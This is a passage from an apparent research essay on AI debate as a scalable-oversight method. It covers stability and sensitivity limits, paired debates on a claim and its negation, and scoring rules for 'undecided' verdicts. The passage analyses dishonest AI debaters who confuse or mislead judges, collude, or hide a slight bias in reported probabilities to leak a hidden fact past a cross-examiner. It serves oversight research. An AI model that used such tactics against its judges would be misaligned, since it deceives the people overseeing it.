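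The soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists but leaves open whether training would find one. It builds the estimator by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. The number of corrections is limited, so the finished estimator is fairly small. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their procedure can't be run. The bound on the estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, so the proof is useful only when each split is small.

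The estimator is also built to respond to one particular prover. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (the prover) commits to a strategy and a follower (the estimator) responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times in training for every update to the prover. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the prover can still benefit from a wrong answer in an individual debate.

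One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post also asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't handle. Another reader asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as rating positive-sounding claims as probable. A prover who writes the subclaims could exploit that bias, and Irving agreed that this is a big problem.

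### Random checks and fractional block sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The challenger only has to work out how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim, and doesn't need to give probabilities or know which subclaims are true.

In their example, a prover claims that a statistical assumption is justified, which everyone agrees is true if a majority of the field's published papers support it. Say there are 300 papers and she lists 200 as supporting the assumption. If the claim is false, at most 150 really do, so she has misreported at least 50, or one sixth of all the papers. Because those 50 are among the 200 she listed, a challenger who checks one of the 200 at random will expose a false report with probability at least 1/4.

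Now suppose there are 99 papers and the prover lists 50. A single misreported paper would overturn the majority, and a random check would find it only one time in 50. Under the new rules the challenger doesn't have to find it. He only has to show that the conclusion depends on individual papers, and she loses even if all 50 papers say what she claims.

| Papers listed as supporting, out of 99 | Misreports needed if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
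|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

With a sensitivity limit of 4, she needs at least 66 supporting papers.

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would change the conclusion if all their answers were flipped. The challenger gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ ≥ 0, keeping the total weight as small as possible while the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. That total is the sensitivity. In the example with 300 papers, every sensitive block includes at least 50 of the 200 listed papers, so each listed paper gets a weight of 1/50 and the total is 200/50 = 4.

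The challenger then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the prover's conclusion is wrong, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. This works for any agreed rule, including those that make some subclaims matter more than others. The revised paper on prover-estimator debate shows that a breakdown is ρ-stable exactly when its sensitivity is at most ρ, so both protocols accept the same arguments.

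A full debate repeats this over *d* levels. At each level the prover splits the current claim and answers every subclaim. She loses at once if her answers don't imply the claim she is defending, or if the sensitivity is above the limit ρ. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random and the debate moves to it. At the bottom, the judge checks a single answer, and the prover wins if it is right.

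A prover whose original answer is wrong loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels (*d* = 3), that is only 1 in 64, so the judge learns very little from a single win by the prover. At that rate, it takes about 293 debates to have a 99% chance of catching her. By comparison, if each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom level would take about 970,000 judgments. In general, the challenger is nearly certain to catch her within about ρ^*d* log *n* debates, where *n* is the length of the question.

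Repeating the debate can lead the judge to reject a true claim because an honest prover made a small mistake. Suppose she lists 66 of 99 papers and is wrong about one, but her claim about the majority is still true. Catching a false majority claim with 99% probability takes 16 debates, and her mistake has about a 22% chance of coming up in at least one of them. If a single loss is enough for rejection, the judge will then reject her true claim. Counting losses would be fairer, since her mistake makes her lose about 1.5% of debates, whereas a false majority claim would make her lose at least 26%.

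Li and colleagues get stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate provides. Their guarantees hold for each question rather than on average, and each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better without a new assumption. Suppose the best available argument has *d* levels, every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and a checker can learn about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. If the checker asks for *m* judgments, there is another case with the opposite right answer where its chance of accepting differs by at most *m*/ρ^*d*. To be right 90% of the time in both cases, it needs at least 0.8ρ^*d* judgments, which means 52 when ρ = 4 and *d* = 3. This holds even if the checker sees the whole breakdown and has an honest challenger's help, provided that the judgments at the bottom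 are all about different things.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) reach a similar condition without a second debater. A single prover convinces a checker of the output of a computation that relies on many human judgments. They cite an earlier proof that this can't work efficiently for every computation. If the output depends on every judgment being right, the checker has to look at all of them. They therefore assume that the output stays the same when a small share of the judgments, ε, are wrong, and the checker then needs roughly 1/ε spot checks. They consider this assumption natural because people make mistakes, and an output that one mistake could overturn wouldn't mean very much. They also cover cases in which the answers follow a simple algebraic formula.

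### Acceptance by passed checks

Most people who use a language model have one model and no challenger. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a review for them that accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks. The claim starts with an evidence value of 1. Each passed check multiplies the value by 1/*q*, where *q* is the highest probability that a false claim could pass that check, however the model answers. The reviewer accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ. She rejects it if it fails a check or if she runs out of rounds. The model's explanations can help her decide what to check, but they don't raise the value.

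She then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ. The guarantee covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and the evidence value isn't the probability that the claim is true.

If δ is 0.05, the value has to reach 20. The programmer's 200 random tests are enough for only one of her two claims. One claim is that fewer than 1.5% of inputs fail. If that were false, a random test would pass with probability at most 0.985, so 199 passes bring the value above 20 and she can accept the claim. The other claim is that the function never returns a negative number. If that were false, there may be only one bad input among 4.3 billion, so after 200 passes the value is about 1.00000005 and the review ends in rejection. She would need almost 13 billion random tests, three times the number of possible inputs, so it would be quicker to try every input once.

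The same thing happens in Zhang and colleagues' running example. A model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists *J* requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks one at random in each round. A schedule with a conflict passes each check with probability at most 1 − 1/*J*. With 20 requirements, she needs 59 random checks to reach a value of 20, but going through the whole list would take only 20 checks.

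More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. Let *a* be the probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer in a round, and *c* the probability that the reviewer carries out the check correctly. The guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim is the product of *a* and *c* over all the rounds. Suppose the model always answers adequately and the organiser carries out 99% of her checks correctly. She needs 60 checks, because her own mistakes might let a conflict through, and the guaranteed probability that she accepts a schedule without conflicts falls to about 55%.

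The method does better when each check is powerful. To check that two matrices multiply to give a third, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which takes much less work than the full multiplication. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so passing five checks gives a value of 32 if the person makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full multiplication, given the same total effort and a person who can make mistakes. Their upper bound on the chance of accepting a wrong product is about 3% with the five checks and 6% with the full multiplication. But these bounds depend on assumed figures for how mentally demanding each method is, and halving the figure for the full multiplication brings its bound under their 5% target too.

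### Correct arguments that lose

An honest estimator can defeat an obfuscated argument by assigning a little doubt to each of many subclaims, but a dishonest one can use the same method against a correct proof.

Suppose a prover has a correct proof with 10,000 steps and lists them all in a single split, with ρ set to 4. If the estimator is honest, she earns 1/16, or 0.0625. If he is dishonest, he gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and says that exactly one step is false, with each step equally likely to be the false one. His numbers are consistent, so she gains nothing until the judge checks a step. The judge will confirm whichever step she picks, but she gains only 0.0001 because the estimator gave that step a probability of 0.9999. If one step were false and she couldn't find it, she would average 0, so the reward hardly distinguishes a correct proof from a flawed one.

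Setting ρ to 10,000 would restore the guarantee for honest provers, but they would then be guaranteed only one hundred-millionth of the final stake. Repeatedly splitting the proof in half doesn't help. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but it takes 14 splits to reach a single step, and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Under Li and colleagues' rules with a limit of 4, the prover would lose if she listed all 10,000 steps at once.

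Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this reduces usefulness but not safety. A prover still can't gain from wrong answers, but some right answers go unrewarded. They add that trainers would notice, because the prover's average reward would fall below a known threshold. Li and colleagues argue that an argument deserves suspicion anyway if every step relies on fallible human judgment and one mistake would invalidate it. That seems right for many arguments, since small doubts about individual steps add up over a long chain.

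The rules also give provers a reason to look for more robust arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a model that has written code. Without finding a bug, the estimator can give low probabilities to the model's claims about the code until the model supplies enough tests that the conclusion no longer depends on any single test. More generally, a prover can back each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and go by the majority. If three reports are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

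But if the three reports share a mistake, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single report. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their protocol checks for independence, and that safety depends on independence when a prover uses this method. So the defence that only usefulness is at stake doesn't cover their main technique for making arguments stable.

Barnes, who had helped discover obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the mathematics but not persuaded that it solved her problem. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that the stability requirement, as defined in 2025, excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The revised definition allows such arguments in principle, with a larger ρ, but this is impractical for long chains. She also thought that the protocol didn't solve her original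 examples. A judge could always have stayed safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes wanted a way to tell which of those arguments were honest.

Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is, and said he wanted more experiments with people. Jacob Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. He wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in that setting.

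Some long chains can avoid this problem in other ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the claims that depend on judgment. A model can also write out a 10,000-step proof in full, as in doubly-efficient debate, so that the challenger can read every step and send the judge only the one it disputes. The problem remains for correct arguments that are too long to write out, cannot be formalised, and have no independent evidence behind them.

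Safety claims may often be of this kind. To show that a program has no security holes, or that a pump never fails, the prover has to rule out every way it could go wrong, because one exception makes the claim false. If she does this case by case, her argument has the same structure as the 10,000-step proof. A general argument that covers all the cases at once might be short enough to check, but she has to find one.

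Rejecting a correct argument can be unsafe. Suppose the only known argument that a pump will fail after several years of use is a long chain of reasoning about its code. Rejecting that argument could leave the pump in use. As with any burden of proof, whether rejection is safe depends on how much harm would come from rejecting a correct argument and how much from accepting a wrong one. How often such cases come up is unknown, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say their paper doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

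## Can a protocol tell an unsupported claim from a false one?

A judge who can only accept or reject a prover's claim will reject both false claims and true claims that the prover couldn't defend, so a rejection alone doesn't show which kind the claim was. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this about prover-estimator debate. They write that a prover with an unstable argument has to lose because their protocol "cannot distinguish between true and false arguments" of that kind.

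Repeating a debate doesn't help the judge tell an unsupported claim from a false one. Call a claim provable if there is an argument for it that meets the judge's standard, and suppose the judge accepts 90% of provable claims and 5% of all others. She then rejects 95% of claims whose negation is provable, and the same share of claims that are provable neither way. After a thousand debates about a programmer's claim X, that her function never returns a negative number, the judge might know quite accurately that X wins 5% of the time. She still wouldn't know whether the function returns a negative number for some input or X just lacks a proof.

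### Questions that always have a proof

The main guarantees for prover-estimator debate avoid the problem by assumption, because they cover only questions whose right answer always has a checkable proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define these questions using two classes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need:

- A set of yes-or-no questions is in NTIME(*T*) if the answer is "yes" exactly when there is a proof of "yes" that a checker can verify in at most *T* steps.
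- A set of questions is in coNTIME(*T*) if the answer is "no" exactly when there is a proof of "no" that a checker can verify in at most *T* steps.

In their version, the checker can also ask for a human judgment on individual points, and each request counts as one step. The guarantees apply to questions in both classes, written NTIME ∩ coNTIME. For each of these questions, either the claim or its negation is provable in principle.

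One such question is whether a number has a prime factor below some limit. If it does, that factor is the proof. If it doesn't, the proof is the full list of the number's prime factors, since a computer can quickly multiply them together and test that each is prime.

But a proof can exist without anybody having it. For example, we may not know whether the smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 is below a given number, even though a short proof of the answer exists. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only provers who know the answers.

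Many questions fall in only one of the two classes, or in neither. Suppose the programmer's function takes two 64-bit integers. If some input makes it return a negative number, that input is a short proof that it can. If no input does, there may be no proof of this that anyone could check in a reasonable time, because there are too many inputs to test and perhaps no general argument that covers them all.

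*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes the same imbalance in computer security. One example can verify the claim that a program has an exploit, which is a Σ₁ statement ("there is an input such that..."), but only a proof can verify the claim that it has none, which is a Π₁ statement ("for every input...").

Some questions have no proof in either direction. In the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski supposes that Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and that no available argument could establish this. A prover who defends "Plato ate fish" should then lose even though the claim is true, and so should a prover who defends "Plato didn't eat fish".

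### Debating X and not-X separately

The Plato example suggests a remedy. One prover defends X in one debate, another defends not-X in a second debate, and each carries the burden of proof. The judge records both results. If she rejects both claims, neither prover has met the burden of proof, which a single debate can't show.

Theorem-proving systems already search for both a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) describes a model that works on automatically translated formal statements, many of which are incorrect. To avoid wasting effort on those, it runs both searches at the same time and stops when either succeeds, or after a fixed number of attempts on each. If both searches run out of attempts, the statement is unsettled. *HERMES* (2025) uses the same method to check individual steps in a language model's reasoning.

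*h1* (2026) instructs its prover that "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" is a fallacy, and allows it to claim a disproof only if it has a counterexample or a proof of the negation that Lean can check. Graders can make the same distinction. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes a test that asks models to prove false statements, and the grading prompt asks separately whether a model called the statement false and whether it only reported finding no proof.

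Demski imagined a dishonest debater who claims that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, defends that by claiming that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on forever. This debater never has to attack the honest argument for 4 and never contradicts himself. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied by suggesting that both players' arguments be explored in parallel "at only 2x the cost". The argument for 4 would soon reach a claim the judge can check, while the argument for 5 would continue forever without reaching one.

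Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so a proof of either the claim or its negation settles the matter. Debate judges, however, make mistakes in both directions. There don't seem to be any published experiments with paired debates like these, so the numbers below are derived from the acceptance rates assumed earlier (90% for provable claims and 5% for all others) and the assumption that the two debates are independent.

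| Result for X, then for not-X | If X is provable | If not-X is provable | If neither is provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, rejected | 85.5% | 0.5% | 4.75% |
| Rejected, accepted | 0.5% | 85.5% | 4.75% |
| Rejected, rejected | 9.5% | 9.5% | 90.25% |
| Accepted, accepted | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.25% |

The judge usually gets the right pair of results, but how much she can conclude from it also depends on how common each kind of claim is. Suppose that of 1,000 claims she judges, 450 are provable, 450 have a provable negation, and 100 can be neither proved nor disproved. If she accepts a claim X and rejects not-X, the probability that X is provable is about 98%.

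Two rejections are much less informative. She gets them for about 90 of the 100 claims that are provable neither way, and for about 86 of the other 900. So a claim rejected twice has only about a 51% chance of being provable neither way. That chance would be 9% if only one claim in a hundred were provable neither way, and about 90% if half were, which may be closer to the situation with open mathematical problems.

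With these numbers, two acceptances nearly always mean that one claim is provable and the judge wrongly accepted the other. She should therefore look for the mistake, even though the result appears to fit the "both" row of the four standings, where there is adequate evidence for and against the claim.

The best way to make two rejections more informative is to use provers who more often succeed in defending provable claims. If the judge accepted 99% of provable claims instead of 90%, the 51% would rise to 91%. Making the judge stricter would help very little. Even if she never accepted an unprovable claim, the 51% would rise only to 53%, because most of the misleading double rejections come from provers who fail to defend a provable claim.

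Repeating the pair of debates might help too. If every debate is independent and both debates in each of two pairs end in rejection, the probability that neither the claim nor its negation is provable rises to 91%. But if the judge rejects 10% of provable claims because the prover can't find their proofs, the same prover will fail on them again, and the probability stays at about 50% after the second pair. A different prover with different methods would be more useful than a rerun.

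The 5% figure also assumes that true but unprovable claims rarely win, which soundness doesn't guarantee because it only limits how often false claims win. When neither X nor not-X is provable, one of them is still true, and a prover could win with it by a lucky guess. If such claims won half their debates, the probability after two rejections would drop from 51% to about 36%.

### Two rejections and the search behind them

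If the judge rejects both X and not-X, these provers couldn't defend either claim to this judge in the time they had. Suppose X is false because of a single bad 32-bit input. With only 200 random tests, the prover of not-X will almost certainly miss that input, and the prover of X can't have a valid proof, so the judge should reject both claims. If the provers could test every input, the prover of not-X would find the bad one, and the judge would accept not-X and still reject X. *HERMES* shows the same dependence on computation in practice, since its performance improves when it is allowed more proof attempts, which take more computation.

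So the record of a double rejection should include who the provers were, what tools they had and how long they searched.

Two rejections can also be evidence for one side, because bad inputs are often easier to find than proofs that none exist. Suppose a team's provers find a bad input in 90% of faulty functions, but find a proof for only half of the functions that have one. If faulty and provably sound functions are equally common and the judge still accepts 5% of unprovable claims, 9.5% of the faulty functions and 47.5% of the provably sound ones will get a double rejection. The odds that a function with two rejections is sound are then five to one, rather than even.

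As in the 2018 debate proposal, a debater could also argue directly that a question can't be settled. Shah said of the Plato example that an honest AI should either say we can't answer with our current information or offer a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate. Anyone who disagreed could try to give a better answer, and would fail. This amounts to a third debate, about whether anybody could settle X with the available evidence. The prover has a fairly good argument in the case of Plato's lunch, since no record of the meal survives, but it would be extremely hard to show that nobody could prove or disprove an open conjecture. In that case, the judge would rightly reject all three claims, because none has adequate support.

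### When every argument has a convincing rebuttal

Everything so far assumes that the judge accepts provable claims more often than other claims. That assumption could fail if debaters can always find a persuasive objection to an honest argument.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski assumes that every dishonest argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show the judge why the argument is bad. Shah pointed out that this isn't enough, because honest arguments might also have convincing but misleading rebuttals. He argued that in the worst case, where every argument has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule based on the judge's decisions can make honesty the only equilibrium (stable way to play).

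Shah reasoned that, under Demski's assumptions, honest arguments differ from dishonest ones within the game only because some honest arguments have no convincing rebuttal. If every honest argument has one, the debaters can't use the game to tell the two kinds apart, and for any honest strategy there will be another that does just as well and sometimes lies. He expected such debates to end either with the second debater conceding whatever the first one claims, or with both producing rebuttals until time runs out and the last speaker wins.

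Demski agreed that, for sufficiently smart players, nothing would then distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. He also thought it safest to assume that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing counterargument to anything, since he had no strong reason to think people could resist every such argument. He still hoped that honest rebuttals are easier to find, so that debaters would learn honest habits in training before they learned to lie well, but he conceded that it would be hard to become confident of this.

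Another commenter argued for pessimism with a thought experiment. Someone with a popular-science grasp of quantum mechanics spends a week talking to two superintelligent AIs and then takes a mathematical test. One AI aims to help her do well and the other aims to make her fail, and she doesn't know which is which. The commenter expected her to do badly, because a few well-chosen half-truths can ruin a fragile understanding, and each takes longer to correct than to state.

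Debating X and not-X separately doesn't solve this problem. If the judge accepts every claim half the time, each of the four possible pairs of results comes up 25% of the time for any claim, so the pair carries no information. Evaluators can test for this by including claims they already know to be true or false. If the judge accepts the known falsehoods about as often as the known truths, her other verdicts are uninformative too. Passing the test is weaker evidence that her verdicts are reliable, because debaters may find it easier to mislead her about open questions than about settled ones.

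### Statements that the judge never ruled on

A debate transcript contains many statements besides the claim under debate. When the prover wins, a reader may assume that the judge accepted the other statements as well.

The stability requirement makes it particularly wrong to assume that a win verifies each of the prover's statements, because the rules deliberately allow for mistakes in individual ones. The prover who lists 66 of 99 papers as supporting a statistical assumption needs only a majority, so her conclusion would still be correct if 16 of those 66 didn't support it. In a single debate, the judge checks at most one of the papers.

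True statements can also mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The prover can establish that it is, while choosing evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge's verdict about safety may be correct, but readers may also come away with a view about the cause, which nobody debated.

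The programmer's function could produce a similar effect. Suppose it returns a negative number for some large inputs and some small ones, and the prover only has to show that one such input exists. If she wants readers to blame integer overflow, she can pick a large one. She deserves to win because the input does give a negative number, but her choice isn't evidence that most such inputs are large.

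Holland and colleagues measure a subtler version in a form of doubly-efficient debate. The prover reports a probability at every step of a long computation, and a cross-examiner can challenge any report he thinks is inaccurate. Suppose the prover also knows a hidden yes-or-no fact, and raises every reported probability slightly if the fact is true or lowers it slightly if the fact is false. Each report is still accurate enough to survive a challenge.

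Their theorems allow a bias of up to 1/(16*d*), where *d* is at least 150 and grows with how sensitive the computation is to errors. This bias is at most about 0.04 percentage points per step and hardly changes the prover's chance of winning. The information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the bias, until the transcript reveals the fact. Even with the largest permitted bias, that product reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The theorem doesn't specify a constant factor, but this route seems to matter mainly for very long computations. Choosing which evidence to present about a bridge could have an effect in a much shorter debate.

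As a partial fix, Holland and colleagues let the cross-examiner challenge the average error over the last *W* steps as well as the error in one step, because random errors tend to cancel out over many steps while a steady bias remains. The check catches biases of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more, so it needs a window of at least 256 steps to catch a bias of 1/(16*d*). A prover with a detectable bias wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased prover with a correct claim wins at least 60%. However, the judge has to do more work, and a bias that keeps changing direction could still average out to zero.

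It's safest to treat a win as verifying only the claim under debate and whatever the judge checked herself. The other statements in the transcript are no more verified or refuted than they were before the debate. If one of them matters, such as what damaged the bridge, it needs its own pair of debates.

### Disagreement resolution

A protocol could end by identifying exactly what the two sides disagree about instead of naming a winner. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that allows this. Two expert models start with different answers to a question. In each round, both look for the crux, which is the premise, step or smaller question behind their disagreement. Each then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. A weaker judge model then reads the transcript and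 gives a final answer.

The discussion can end with the experts agreeing on the right answer, agreeing on the wrong one (an "agreement trap"), or still disagreeing. A remaining disagreement could be very useful for an unsettled claim if the experts have found the point it depends on. For example, two models that disagree about Java's absolute-value function might narrow the dispute to whether Java's integers have 32 bits, which anyone can look up.

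The experiment used about 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts was initially right. The table shows accuracy for each pair of experts, averaged over three question sets and two weak judges.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
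| Separate arguments from each expert | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and questions, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two first answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judges did better on average when they read separate arguments from experts who never interacted than when they read debates. Always taking the first answer from Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2 would have scored slightly higher than disagreement resolution, though a judge would have to know in advance which expert was better.

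The advantage of disagreement resolution over debate also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, disagreement resolution was 6.3 percentage points ahead for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from the conflict itself. They also assume that the experts are generally trying to find the truth, and say that a dishonest expert would be a problem for both methods.

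The results provide almost no evidence about unresolved disagreements as an outcome. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, only 12 discussions ended with the experts still disagreeing, and the model chose one of their two answers every time. Every question had a right answer that one expert had given at the start, so the experiment couldn't show whether experts would leave an unanswerable question open or talk each other into an answer.

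There is some reason to expect the latter. GPT-4o-mini adopted the experts' shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed, so nearly all its mistakes must have come from agreement traps. Its accuracy implies that the experts settled on the wrong answer for about a third of the questions, even though one expert had started with the right answer. The judge would have had little warning from their stated confidence, because the calibration scores imply that they mostly reported high confidence whether right or wrong.

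## How should a verdict of "undecided" be rewarded?

A judge who can answer "undecided" doesn't have to call a claim false just because nobody has proved it. But once developers train debaters on her verdicts, the debaters will seek or avoid that answer depending on how it is rewarded. Similarly, when models are trained to answer questions or grade claims, giving no reward for "I don't know" encourages them to guess, while giving too much encourages them to stop answering.

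### Wins, losses and draws

In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, whatever one debater gains the other loses. Suppose the prover gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and *u* for "undecided", and the challenger gets the opposite. Setting *u* = −1 gives default-false, because the prover loses unless she verifies her claim. Setting *u* = +1 gives default-true, and setting *u* = 0 makes "undecided" a draw. The calculation that follows is a simple model, not a published result.

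Suppose the prover's claim is false and she would lose a clear debate, earning −1. If she confuses the judge into saying "undecided", she earns *u* instead, which is 1 + *u* more. A challenger who faces a true claim would also earn −1 in a clear debate. If he confuses the judge into saying "undecided", he earns −*u*, which is 1 − *u* more.

| Prover's reward for "undecided" (*u*) | Gain from confusion, prover with a false claim | Gain from confusion, challenger facing a true claim |
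|---|---|---|
| −1 (default-false) | 0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 (draw) | 1 | 1 |
| +1 (default-true) | 2 | 0 |

The two gains always add up to 2, the difference between winning and losing, so changing *u* shifts the temptation from one debater to the other without reducing the total. Rewarding debaters according to the judge's confidence has the same problem. If the prover's reward rises linearly from −1 to +1 with the judge's probability for the claim, she gains 1 by moving the judge from 0 to 0.5, just as she would from a draw.

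The best *u* depends partly on who can cause confusion more easily. Obfuscated arguments favour a dishonest prover, which is a reason to set *u* low, as prover-estimator debate in effect does. But the prover then gets almost no reward for some correct arguments, like the 10,000-step proof.

If both debaters can confuse the judge equally easily, there is a case for scoring "undecided" as a draw. Suppose an attempt to confuse the judge works half the time, and a debater whose attempt fails pays the opponent a fine. The attempt is worthwhile only if the gain from confusion exceeds the fine. With a draw, a fine slightly above 1 deters both debaters. Under default-false, the fine must be above 2 to deter the challenger.

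The reward also affects which claims a prover makes. Suppose a function has passed 200 tests, and she claims that it never returns a negative number. She expects to win 5% of debates about this claim, lose 5% and leave the judge undecided in the other 90%. The wins and losses cancel, so her average reward is 0.9*u*. If *u* is positive, she gains on average by making a claim she can't support. If *u* is negative, she does better by claiming that fewer than 1.5% of inputs give a negative result, for which she has good evidence.

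### Penalising both debaters

The total temptation can shrink only if the rewards stop adding up to zero. If each debater gets *v* for "undecided", a debater who is certain to lose can gain 1 + *v* by confusing the judge. This gain falls to zero when *v* = −1.

In the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah suggested letting the judge say "I don't know", in which case nobody gets a reward or the debaters split it. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, splitting the reward gives each debater 0.5, which is a draw, while giving no reward leaves each with 0, the same as a loss, which is *v* = −1 on the scale used here.

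Shah made the narrower claim that, in debate, a judge with this option could settle in one round any question whose answer has a short proof she can check, presumably because she could reject answers without one. Abram Demski replied that people are too easy to manipulate. He imagined a judge who, without checking the distance, approves any travel route that an AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful". The option to say "undecided" doesn't help such a judge, because she wrongly believes she has settled the question.

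Vojtěch Kovařík had already argued against penalising both sides in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020). He imagined a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in her opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise her chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. She would speak up if confusion meant a draw, but not if it meant both debaters lost.

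His example works if we read the figures this way. If she stays silent, she wins half the time, so her average reward is 0. If she speaks up, the judge is confused 10% of the time, and she wins 55% of the remaining debates. She therefore wins 49.5% of all debates and loses 40.5%, while 10% end undecided, so her average reward is 0.09 + 0.1*v*.

| Reward to each debater for "undecided" (*v*) | Gain to a losing debater from confusing the judge | Gain from pointing out the flaw |
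|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.09 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.04 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.01 |

A moderate penalty (*v* = −0.5) halves the temptation here and still leaves her a reason to speak. But if the flaw were harder to explain and confused the judge 20% of the time, even this penalty would silence her. The flaws that go unmentioned are the ones a judge finds hardest to see for herself, and catching those is the main reason for having a second debater.

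(Default-false has the same effect on provers. With *u* = −1, a prover loses whenever the judge is undecided, so she too has a reason not to mention a hard-to-explain flaw in the challenger's objection.)

Kovařík worried more broadly about collusion. If both debaters lose reward when a debate is inconclusive, they share an interest in keeping things simple for the judge, even when the simple answer is wrong. The full penalty also doesn't deter a debater who is certain to lose from confusing the judge, because that debater does equally badly either way.

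### Demski's +1/−2 rule

Demski proposed scoring each statement instead of the whole debate. After every turn, the judge considers the new statement, assuming nobody will refute it. If it seems to defeat the previous argument, the speaker gets 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A concession or an unconvincing reply scores 0. Points accumulate until the debate stops at random or nobody has more to say.

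In his example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person's next apartment might not allow pets, and recommends bringing donuts to work. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, and the second concedes. Each has defeated the other once, so both finish with a score of −1.

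The penalty is set at 2 to make conceding better than lying. Suppose a debater has run out of honest replies but could make a false one that the judge will believe and the opponent will then refute. With a penalty of 1, he gains a point now and loses it on the next turn, unless the debate stops first. If the debate has a 10% chance of stopping, he gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, so he does better to lie. With a penalty of 2, he averages 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points, so he does better to concede.

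This relies on the opponent being willing to refute the liar. She gains 1 by exposing the lie, but loses 2 if he answers with another convincing falsehood. If she thinks he will do so more than half the time, she should concede and let the lie stand. Shah raised this objection, and Demski agreed that it was "really bad". Demski later added a note to the essay acknowledging that he hadn't given much of an argument for abandoning zero-sum scoring. Shah also made the more general point that no scoring rule can single out honesty if every argument has a convincing rebuttal, and this applies to Demski's rule too.

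One advantage of Demski's rule is that both debaters can be honest. In zero-sum debate, one side usually has to defend the worse answer, so trainers with a tool for detecting lies couldn't punish every lie without ruining that side's role. But honest debaters under Demski's rule would concede very early, which leaves little material for teaching models to refute lies.

### When should a model answer?

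A model answering questions without an opponent still has to choose between guessing and abstaining. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score.

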